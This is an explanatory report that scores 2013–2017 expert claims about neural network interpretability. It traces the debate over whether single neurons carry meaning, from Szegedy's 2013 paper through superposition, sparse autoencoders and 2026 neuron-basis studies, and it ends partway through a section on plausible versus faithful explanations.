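# Expert predictions of 2013 to 2017 about neural network interpretability, robustness and self-driving cars, and how they held up

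## What was predicted, and how a past claim can be scored

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Between 2013 and 2017, as these programs took over image and speech recognition, researchers and company executives made many public claims about them. Some said that nobody could tell why a network gave the answer it did. Others concerned a newly found weakness and whether engineers could fix it. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misidentify it. Many of the claims were about self-driving cars and the year they would arrive. As of December 2026, enough time has passed to check many of these predictions, but it is often harder to establish what the speaker meant.

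### Units, layers and training

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which the journalist Davide Castelvecchi wrote for *Nature* in October 2016 and *Scientific American* also published, gives the standard description. Units in the bottom layer take in data, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each unit in the next layer combines the numbers it receives by a simple rule and passes the result up, until the top layer produces an answer such as "cat" or "dog".

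The rule is short. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.3, the total is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second weight is −4 instead, the total falls to −0.1, so the output is 0. A unit's output is called its activation, and everything a network computes about one photograph is a long list of activations, layer by layer.

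Training, not a programmer, sets a network's weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can classify pictures that were not in the training set. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) lists the dimensions of AlexNet, the best-known network of the period. Two of its neighbouring layers have 4,096 units each, so the connections between those two layers alone have nearly 17 million weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all the weights, but they have no labels linking them to features such as whiskers. The usual word for this is opacity, which means that people can see a model's inputs and outputs but cannot say why one led to the other.

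### One competition, three disputes

Experts made so many claims in such a short time largely because of one competition. From 2010 the ImageNet challenge gave every entrant the same training photographs, about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and ranked programs by how often the right label was missing from their five best guesses. Nobody entered a deep network, meaning one with many layers, in the first two years, and the best error rate was 25.8%, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 one team entered a deep network, AlexNet, which cut the error to 16.4%, about ten points below the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entrant was using deep networks, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives that year's winning error as 6.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015, which beat the roughly 5%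 of a trained human, and 2.25% for 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track.

A method had gone from absent to dominant in about two years, and its users could not say what it had learned. Szegedy and colleagues ran experiments on AlexNet and several other networks, and raised two of the three disputes in a single paper. They questioned whether individual units carry any meaning of their own, and they introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get them wrong.

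Self-driving cars were the standard example of an opaque system with lives at stake, and the example predated the deep learning boom. In 1991, according to Scientific American, Carnegie Mellon graduate student Dean Pomerleau was training a neural network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle swerved on the approach to a bridge and he had to grab the wheel. The network had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the bridge confused it. In the same article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune worries that attackers could send a self-driving car into a billboard that its network classifies as road. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, the journalist Will Knight (2017) also used a car to illustrate a machine whose workings nobody really knows.

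Interpretability, robustness and self-driving cars are less closely connected than this suggests, so a claim about one needs its own evidence. Pomerleau found the fault in his network by testing it on many different pictures and watching how its output changed. A company might therefore build a safe car around a network that nobody understands. Someone might also explain a network in detail and find that small changes to its input still make it fail.

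### Which statements count

A statement qualifies for scoring if a named researcher or executive made it, a record of it survives from 2013 to 2017, and something observable follows from it. The last condition is broad. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) count as a prediction anything that constrains what a person expects of the future, including "if A happens, B will follow" and "this will never work".

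Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sorts old forecasts by whether anyone can now score them. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which is easy to check. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can score it without first deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. The 1964 forecast lacks a resolution criterion, an observation fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. Most claims about neural networks also lack one, so the scorer has to supply it afterwards.

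Scorers can easily cheat when they have to make a vague claim testable. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) discuss the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that artificial intelligence is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence of arithmetic. His argument can't be tested as it stands because it puts no limit on what a machine can do. They extract a weaker, testable claim from it, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. But a scorer could use the same method to weaken a favoured claim until it is bound to be true, or to strengthen a disliked one until it is bound to be false. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable version and leaving the testing for later.

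The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, one day after the period ends. He put a year on most of them and has checked them every January since, including in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Because these predictions are so useful, this report includes claims from January 2018 and labels them as just outside the period.

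The claims that qualify are of four kinds, and a miss does not mean the same thing in each.

A *dated forecast* names an event and a year, so we can score it mostly by checking whether the event happened by then. For example, Brooks did not expect driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028.

An *undated forecast* gives no year. Jean-Roch Vlimant, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told Scientific American about a machine that scientists would feed with data until "it would come back with the laws of nature". The passing of time can't refute a claim like this, because it could still come true later. That gives it an unearned advantage over forecasts that name a year. The best one can do is judge how far the world has moved towards it in a decade, and call it "failed" only if something has ruled it out.

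Another kind of claim is the *finding presented as a lasting truth*. Scientific papers contain few explicit forecasts, but they do contain results stated in the present tense. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, report that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They had examined a handful of networks and three collections of images, but they stated the result for deep neural networks in general, so a reader who believed it in 2013 had reason to expect the same of networks trained years later. Only the general statement is scored here, and it can be wrong even if the measurements are sound.

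A *company target* is a date or number that a firm sets for itself. For example, Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, said it would expand from five major US cities to ten during 2026, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Unlike a weather forecaster, a firm can work to make its target come true, and it announces targets partly to impress investors, customers and its own staff. A missed target is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than a missed forecast. Targets still get scored because people plan around them.

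### Five verdicts and two readings

A claim is *borne out* if what it predicted happened by its stated date, or by December 2026 if it gave no date. It is *partly borne out* if one separable part came true and another did not. It *failed* if the date passed without the event, or if later evidence contradicts it. It is *undecided* if its meaning is clear but its date is still to come or the evidence points both ways. It is *too vague to score* if no observation could settle it.

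A forecast counts as failed if the event happens late, with a note of how late it was. A forecast that says "around" a date is allowed some leeway. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, which gives instructions to volunteers marking the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, makes the same distinction. If a pandemic comes a little after 2018, a prediction of one "in 2018" is false or weakly false, while a prediction of one "around 2018" is true or weakly true. The volunteers used a scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. That single middle category combines claims that need more time with claims that more time won't settle, and it seems better to separate them. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists, lists some predictions as too far ahead to judge and others as too vague.

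Scores for past predictions depend heavily on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. Of the 531 judgments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" (27% and 15%) and 46% were "false" or "weakly false"; the volunteers could not classify the rest. An investigation commissioned by Kurzweil himself found 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 94%. Luu, who marked much more strictly, checked the list behind a widely repeated success rate of 86% and got 7%. These assessments did not all use the same list, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but differences between lists can hardly explain a range from 7% to 94%.

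Scorers have the most discretion when a claim is ambiguous. Volunteers scoring Kurzweil's predictions were told to go by intuition when his wording was unclear, which is sensible when many people's intuitions can offset one another, but not for a lone scorer. An ambiguous claim therefore gets two verdicts, one on its literal wording and one on what the audience of the time took it to mean, judging by press reports, replies and what the speaker left uncorrected.

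When the two verdicts agree, as they often do, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Muehlhauser similarly notes that a loosely worded forecast can still be scored if it is true on every reasonable reading, or false on every one. Another 1964 forecast he discusses is harder to score. It expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people, so giving it a single verdict means choosing one of these readings without saying so.

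Brooks's scorecard has a category called "hemming and hawing" for outcomes that look like what the industry promised but differ from what people understood the promise to mean. He puts Waymo's taxis there because people in remote centres can step in with instructions. By the middle of 2026 he had nonetheless loosened his definition of driverless to include such services, and he still expected his 2028 prediction to hold. Loosening the definition was honest because he had predicted that the event would not happen yet, and a wider definition made that prediction easier to prove wrong.

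Some sentences mix a forecast with advice. After listing the hopes for deep learning in medicine, in finance and across whole industries, Knight wrote that "this won't happen—or shouldn't happen" unless people found ways to make the technique more understandable. Wide adoption of opaque systems would refute the forecast that this "won't" happen, but not the advice that it "shouldn't". Knight is a journalist and so falls outside the selection rule, but when a researcher makes a statement of this form, the verdict covers only the forecast.

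Each claim gets two verdicts, one on its wording and one on how it was understood. This gives every speaker two chances to be right but also two to be wrong, because neither verdict cancels the other. A claim that holds as worded but fails as understood is recorded as right on the first reading and wrong on the second.

### What a probability would add

Verdicts are crude. A forecaster who states a probability allows a finer measure, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let p be the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The cost of the forecast is

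(p − outcome)²

and a lower cost is better. Take three imaginary forecasters, who give different probabilities that a certain city will have driverless buses by a certain date:

| Stated probability | Cost if the buses do not come | Cost if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The score squares the error to reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they say 0.7 and 0.30 if they say 1.

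Averaging over many forecasts also shows calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance should occur. Muehlhauser considers a forecaster who is right half the time. If that person always said 50%, the calibration is perfect and the average squared error is 0.25. If the person always said 90%, the average squared error is 0.41. Good calibration is not the same as knowledge, because anyone can achieve it by giving even odds on coin tosses.

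Most claims from 2013 to 2017 came without a probability. They appeared in papers, interviews and product announcements, where nobody was asking for one. Formal forecasting exercises are often no better. In the long-range ones that Muehlhauser examined, forecasters usually gave no degree of confidence, or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people use for very different probabilities. Assigning a probability now would be guesswork. Suppose an executive said flatly that cars would drive themselves by 2020. If we read that as certainty, the squared error of the missed forecast is 1. If the executive would have said 0.7 when pressed, it is 0.49. No record shows which reading is right, so we can only judge whether the claim came true, not give it a numerical score.

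A verdict also doesn't reflect how hard the forecast was. "In ten years the world will have more than five billion people" is a safe prediction. *Futurist predictions* gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect record, but notes that he mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Two people with the same number of correct claims may differ greatly in skill.

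### How the exercise can mislead

Hindsight is the most obvious danger, because an outcome starts to look obvious once it is known. Armstrong and colleagues, who cite a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on this point, admit that they could not properly say how surprising Kurzweil's predictions had been when he made them. As a precaution worth copying, they told their volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning in 1999, and to ignore how impressive it looked from 2009. Their history of the field also describes the researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of artificial intelligence. They were the best-qualified people alive to predict the field's progress, and they were wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider, wrote a hostile critique in 1965 that turned out to be largely right. Trusting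 the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus was still reasonable on the evidence of the time, so scoring a claim as failed does not mean that the person was foolish to make it.

Selection is harder to guard against. Muehlhauser complains that people defend long-range forecasting by listing a few prescient examples, or dismiss it by listing a few disasters. Luu tried to avoid this by starting from Wikipedia's list of futurists. All of them had poor records, so he added some better predictors from memory for contrast, which he says may have biased the result. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions from a systematic search of the literature. Among the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, they could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. Requiring a named speaker, a surviving record and a checkable consequence is a weaker safeguard than such a search. It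 excludes rumour and paraphrase, but it still misses the dull, correct remarks that no reporter wrote down, and bold claims get quoted more. A figure such as "60% of the experts were right" would therefore mean very little.

The meanings of terms also change. "Self-driving car" once meant a private car that needed no driver and now mostly means a taxi service, and the meaning of "flying car" has changed even more. When Brooks made predictions about flying cars in 2018, he meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. The machines now called flying cars are electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels. If one of them went on general sale tomorrow, a careless scorer could mistakenly count it against his forecast. "Interpretable" and "robust" need the same care. A scorer should use the meaning a word had when the speaker used it, and can include a later meaning only as a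 second reading, labelled as such.

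## Does a single neuron mean anything?

When Szegedy and colleagues wrote their 2013 paper, researchers often studied networks one unit at a time. Older vision programs had encouraged this habit, because a single feature in them, such as the mix of colours in a picture, was often easy to interpret. Researchers hoped a network's units would be too. To find out what a unit did, they collected the pictures that activated it most and looked for something the pictures had in common. If all of them showed wheels, they called the unit a wheel detector. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units, and the combinations looked just as meaningful.

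### The 2013 test

Let φ(x) stand for the activations of one layer when the network processes picture x, written as a list with one number per unit. Let I be a set of pictures that played no part in training. The picture that most excites unit number i is

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I

Here argmax means "the x that makes the following quantity largest". The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The list eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, so the sum is simply the activation of unit i. To test a mixture, Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with another list, v:

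x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

The list v describes a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as a single measurement. A random direction has randomly chosen weights.

Szegedy and colleagues kept the pictures at or near the maximum, printed them in rows and judged by eye what each row had in common. They began with a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One unit's row contained only 0s, 5s and 6s, and in the caption they described the unit as sensitive to a lower round stroke. One random direction produced a row of 2s, which they attributed to the loop at the lower left. They then ran the same comparison on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, and again the rows for both units and random directions seemed to have a theme.

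From these rows they inferred that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that holds the meaning in a network's high layers. They compared this to word vectors, the lists of numbers that some programs learn for words. Directions in the space of these vectors capture relations and analogies between words. Rotating all the vectors together preserves these relations but changes the numbers at each position, so no single position is likely to mean much.

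The paper claims that directions carry meaning, that individual units are no easier to interpret than random directions, and, in its abstract, that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions". Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, directions could carry meaning in a network whose units were still far easier to interpret than random mixtures of units.

### Why similar top pictures prove little

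A layer with two units is enough to show the weakness of the test. If pictures of kind A give the activations (10, 0) and pictures of kind B give (0, 4), each unit responds to only one kind of picture, so the units are as meaningful as they could be. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes the two units.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Kind B | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
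| A faint example of A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

The direction gives A a score of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B a score of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Its top pictures are therefore all of kind A, as unit 1's are, and anyone who looked only at those would mistake it for an A detector. But a faint A (bottom row) scores 1.6, less than an ordinary B, so the two kinds mix further down the ranking. They never mix in unit 1's ranking, because every B scores zero there.

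The same thing happens in large layers because pictures with similar activations get similar scores. The squares of a direction's weights add up to 1 here, so the scores of two pictures can't differ by more than the distance between their lists of activations. Training a network to sort pictures into categories tends to give pictures of the same category similar activations in the high layers. When one handwritten 2 tops the ranking, other 2s with nearly the same activations must score nearly as high. Almost any direction should therefore produce a row of similar pictures, whether or not the units are special.

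Judging the pictures by eye also weakened the evidence. People easily find a theme in ten pictures, particularly if they can use a caption like "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which Szegedy and colleagues gave to one unit. They didn't report how many rows of pictures had a theme, or use judges who didn't know which rows came from units. They did warn that the pictures that most strongly activate a unit explain a network's behaviour on only a small part of its possible inputs.

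More elaborate methods have since had the same trouble. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which standard techniques gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the usual statistics found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative. Random directions were a good alternative in 2013, but the test was so easy that they passed it.

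### Rotating the units

Other early evidence suggested that individual units were meaningful. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, one of Szegedy's co-authors, traced a unit's activation back to the pixels that caused it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, count Zeiler and Fergus's work among the early studies that found units closely aligned with recognisable concepts.

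Networks trained on text gave clearer examples. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained networks to predict text one character at a time. Some cells, which are units with a memory, tracked the length of the current line, or whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets. A description like "on inside quotation marks" is much stricter than a theme in a row of photographs, because one can check it at every character of a document and not only where the cell is most active. But a few readable cells don't show that units in general are easier to read than random mixtures of units, since showing that requires measuring both.

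*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, tested the 2013 claim, which it named as the default assumption. It replaced judgment by eye with a count based on many pictures whose parts people had labelled by hand, marking for instance which pixels belonged to a lamp. A unit counted as a lamp detector if the places where it was most active overlapped enough with the places labelled "lamp". A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had at least one matching unit.

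They then rotated the layer. The layer they used has 256 units and belongs to a version of AlexNet that had learned to recognise places. If f(x) is its list of activations and Q is a random rotation, the rotated list is

r = Q f(x)

Each entry of r is a random direction in the original layer. A rotation doesn't destroy any information, and the rest of the network, g, can undo it before carrying on:

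g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x))

Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The rotated network produces exactly the same output as the original for every picture, so it is just as accurate. The researchers could also rotate the layer partway and count the matching concepts at each step.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer account of the work, reports that rotation significantly reduced the number of concepts in both networks that were rotated. If the 2013 claim were right, the number should have stayed about the same, because one set of directions would be as good as another. The rotated network was just as accurate but had fewer readable units, so accuracy alone does not guarantee them.

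The count depends on a list of concepts that people chose, which is a fair standard because "interpretable" means interpretable to people. Random directions might still match concepts that nobody thought to label.

There is also a mechanical reason for units to be special. The rule that sets negative totals to zero acts on each unit separately, so a unit can act as a switch that is off for most inputs. An arbitrary mixture of units can't do this as directly. Rotation can also remove this pattern, for example by turning a layer's activations from (10, 0, 0, 0), with one unit active, into (5, 5, 5, 5), with all four active.

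The 2013 observation was still partly right. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *How to understand "individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space"?*, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results. They found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, which is roughly what we would expect from the two-unit example.

Units are also not the best directions in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's units with its principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most from picture to picture. Explanations based on units captured less of what the network does and were harder to understand. This supports the idea that meaning is spread across the space, but not the claim about random directions, because principal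 components are calculated from the data.

### More concepts than units

Even researchers who favored interpreting individual units kept finding some that made no sense. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

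From 2022 the leading explanation was superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are units, so that concepts share units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its standard form. It sounds impossible, but a small example shows how it can work. Take two units that may output negative as well as positive numbers, and give three concepts the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

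These point to the three corners of a triangle. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying and adding, as before, gives a score of 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative scores to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct, so two units have stored three concepts. If the first two concepts occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network still detects the right pair, but at half strength. This works well when most concepts are absent most of the time, as "cat" and "car" are. The drawback is that neither unit has a meaning of its own, since each helps represent more than one concept.

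Superposition partly revived the 2013 paper's claim. If superposition is common, meaning does lie in directions, and people who study single units are studying the wrong thing. But only particular directions that the network has learned carry this meaning, and researchers have to find them.

The main tool for finding them was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a long list of directions. In symbols,

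activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here the d's are directions and the f's are their strengths. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of units. Training rewards the second network for an accurate rewriting and penalises it for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Ideally, each direction with a nonzero strength stands for one concept.

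*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued for this approach and applied it to a small language model. It argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons are polysemantic. By 2024 researchers had applied the method to a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, producing lists of up to 34 million directions. People could interpret many of the directions. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and strengthening or weakening one changed the model's behaviour in the way its label suggested.

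A readable list can still leave out most of what matters. One way to check is to replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and following a computation through the model requires several. Bushnaq also thought that the usual way of reporting the damage hid its size. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error by the same amount takes more computing power when the error is already low.

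In 2025 Google DeepMind also reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoding is one of the methods that can yield plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing. By the end of 2025 researchers had given up on single units in favour of sparse autoencoders, which they no longer fully trusted.

### Back to neurons in 2026

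The first sign of a reversal came in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse means that only a few matter at any one time. The original network therefore already provided the sparsity that was one of the main reasons for training a second network, the autoencoder.

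In October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to find the examples that persuaded the field that networks were tangled, and he now thinks that he and others misread them. His essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Earlier figures were far lower. He recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about it.

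Neurons in current language models can output negative as well as positive numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. The 90% is a share of these poles, not of neurons, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have a main job at both, and some of those would have two different jobs.

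Cammarata notes that the figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the figure changes with how many weak activations the audit includes. He attributes most apparent mixtures to growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots because each step followed from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

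Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. He added ordinary design improvements that later networks have adopted, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the layer's units were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each unit. But he found that the units of smaller networks covered broader categories, with one unit for cars in general where a larger network had units for many kinds of car. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, even the famous cat-and-car unit has a simpler explanation than superposition, because it responded to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share.

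In November Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

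These tests are much harder than looking at the pictures that activate a neuron most, because an attempt to predict when a neuron fires, or to replace it, can fail. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because distinguishing a passage about Colorado from random text is easier than distinguishing it from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues limit their claim to strong activations and accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

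Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity held in other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000 neurons for each token. The falling share supports the view that networks use their neurons selectively. But explaining a single prediction still requires reading far more neurons in a large model than in a small one, even if every neuron is clear.

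The group also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own test model. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one always-on expert. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not the 7.8% implied by the headline figure.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that the layers share. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, although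 it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

By that measure, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another would not count toward that 1%. They also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So knowledge is spread across many neurons, as people who doubted that single neurons were meaningful had said, but the individual neurons can still be interpreted.

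In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested the neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no extra training, but it doesn't suggest that reading neurons has solved a problem that other tools could not.

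Cammarata's essay met strong resistance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one answer. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

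Another doubt is that a neuron's description may hold for the ordinary text researchers use in these tests but fail in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted to look inside models because models behave unexpectedly in those situations.

### Scoring the three claims

The claim that directions carry meaning is *borne out*, both as worded and as readers understood it. Principal components describe AlexNet better than its units do, and researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find many readable directions in language models. The 2026 results suggest that many of the meaningful directions are individual neurons and that a single fact still involves many neurons, which is consistent with the claim.

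The claim that units are no better than random directions *failed*. The rotation experiment contradicted it within four years, on the same type of network. Szegedy and colleagues had qualified the claim with the words "according to various methods of unit analysis", and it accurately described what they saw in their rows of pictures, but the verdict here is on the general claim.

Readers in 2013 would have taken "uninterpretable solutions" to mean that nobody could say what these networks had learned. In that sense the phrase is *borne out*, and it remained a fair description for about a decade. Cammarata calls his retrained InceptionV1, whose original design dates from 2014, the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

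Taken literally, "uninterpretable" means that the solutions cannot be interpreted, and that claim is *undecided*. The evidence on single neurons has moved sharply against it since January 2026. However, much of that evidence comes from the two companies' own researchers, and the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B comes from a preliminary audit with adjustable thresholds. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure next with its own labelling study.

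## Can people learn why a model gave a particular answer?

A doctor who wants to know why a program diagnosed flu in one patient needs an explanation of that single decision, and a list of what the network's neurons detect is of little use. In 2016 three researchers published a method that they said could explain the decisions of any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In the same year DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited bids for a large programme on explanation. Many of the explanations that came out of this work convinced people, but researchers were slower to test whether they were true.

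### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is correct. It is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what in the model produced the answer.

People can easily explain a program's behaviour in a way that is plausible but false. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The network played well. It sometimes headed towards an enemy and turned onto a side path at the last moment, which anyone watching would have taken for dodging.

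If the network was moving to dodge an enemy, it should have behaved differently when there was no enemy to dodge. Druce and colleagues removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The score fell sharply every time, and the network reacted to the changes in no consistent way. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule about enemies. The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable".

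"It is repeating the move it learned for this screen" is arguably a faithful explanation, but a disappointing one, because it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do on a new screen. The method behind this finding also works for other models. An explanation implies that changing some particular thing would have changed the answer, so a tester can change that thing and see whether the answer changes.

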